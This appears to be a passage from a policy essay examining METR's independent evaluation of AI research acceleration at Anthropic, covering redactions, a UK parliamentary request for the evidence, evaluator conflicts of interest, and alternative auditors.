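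METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

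The public wording was not false, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3, and Anthropic had no reason to think the true figure was that low. Whether the wording was careless or deliberate, only someone with both versions could have seen the problem. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR both versions and letting it publish the comparison.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further after reading her colleagues' work. She thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for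 "dramatic acceleration".

The investigation still depended on Anthropic. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. If someone had falsified the records, METR might well have missed it. After a review in 2025, METR had acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game them.

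According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also cancelled one planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That division is much easier to check than a judgement of risk, and many outsiders would like to know it. Anthropic may have had a good commercial reason to keep it private, but METR could have provided a figure so that outsiders didn't have to rely on the company's claim.

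### The evidence Anthropic removed

*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Amodei's September promise to let evaluators publish their findings included findings about the access they did or didn't receive. Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive information, but not to remove findings for being unfavourable.

In November Anthropic used its right to redact extensively. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

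METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. So Anthropic met O'Neill's condition for acceptable secrecy, because it was open about withholding information. But it didn't meet Cotra's, because readers can't work out for themselves whether the evidence supports a factor of two and have to trust METR's judgement much more than METR would like.

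The amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a company is, because an evaluator who sees more will usually have to leave more out. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under much worse terms, which let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to give away.

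Anthropic's reason for the redactions also has some merit. If the pace of AI research is what makes it dangerous, then information about how to speed it up is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so nobody can tell from them which motive was stronger. METR had seen the material and could have vouched for the redactions, but according to Brinsa it recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

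Members of the British parliament have tried to see the evidence themselves. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

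Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that this was no reason to keep them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

His distinction is a good one, because White's reason applies to other AI developers and not to a committee of MPs. Committees do sometimes leak, and the MPs would need a technical adviser to make much sense of the data. But an adviser who read the evidence and confirmed that it supported METR's conclusion would give the public a second checker without revealing anything to competitors. Byrne has little power to insist, because Commons committees have no effective way to punish a foreign company that refuses them. Congress is better placed to insist, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

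### METR's ties to the companies it checks

While the evidence stays hidden, public confidence in the result depends on METR's character, which critics had begun to question before the November reports appeared. Curi (2026) sets out their complaints in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. Critics also pointed to links between METR staff and effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI.

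METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluating them.

These replies address money and dates better than they address friendships between auditors and staff. Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called embedding evaluators beside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, said auditors start going to Friday staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. He wants an audit team to have the same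 roles as the development team, and most people who can fill those roles learned how at an AI company.

METR isn't unusual in this respect, and people move around quickly. Since working on the Carnegie study of SB 53, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose these moves in notes beside their names.

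During the Anthropic project, a member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. A rule that evaluators can't join a company they have recently evaluated would be a stronger safeguard, though it might make it harder for METR to recruit.

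The two main suspicions about METR are that friendships at Anthropic might make its staff too kind to the company, and that the outlook they share with effective altruists might make them too quick to see danger. The published work gives some evidence against the first, since METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and said that the company's August report understated the acceleration. It gives less evidence against the second, because a finding that AI is accelerating fits what worried researchers have long expected. That finding also supports Amodei's call for a slower pace, so METR and Anthropic may not have had opposing interests like those of Ostrom's two farmers, and Anthropic's agreement with METR shouldn't reassure a sceptic much.

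METR's dependence on access deserves more attention than its staff's private lives. An ordinary auditor worries about losing fees, but METR doesn't need Anthropic's money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. However, it can't do this kind of work unless companies give it access, and it has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether they do. Hardin would expect an evaluator in that position to protect its relationship with the companies. A legal right of access for evaluators would remove that pressure, which no promise from METR or Anthropic can do.

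### Other candidates

Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it agreed in December 2025 to help sell Anthropic's models to businesses, which gives it a clearer stake in the results than any that critics have found at METR.

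Other candidates have come from outside the AI safety world. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, already tests AI for its clients, and its head of AI complained to Curi that too many evaluations measure only how well a model performs. A former adviser to President Trump suggested John Carmack, a well-known video game programmer. Carmack is clearly outside METR's circle, but the work can take a long time. The Anthropic project took more than 27 weeks of one person's full-time work to answer one main question about one company.

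Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. This is the closest proposal to Wheeler's two compilers, since the reviewers would be experts and would want to find faults. It might work for testing finished models, but it couldn't have produced METR's November findings, because the evidence Anthropic removed is what it wants to keep from other developers.

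Governments could inspect companies without an invitation. But White House officials preferred to let the industry police itself, at least in September. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill.

Each extra checker is also another place secrets can leak from. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Such incidents are a better reason for a company to choose evaluators carefully, and let them read the most sensitive material only on the company's own computers, than to admit fewer of them.

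None of the candidates is both expert and free of ties, and looking for one that is may be a mistake. The earlier calculation suggests choosing a second checker whose likely errors differ from the first's. If METR's staff are too inclined to see acceleration, another team with the same training and friends will probably agree with them, while a defence contractor or a sceptical economist might not. Anthropic could ask one of these outsiders to read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish a single page on whether the evidence supports METR's estimate.
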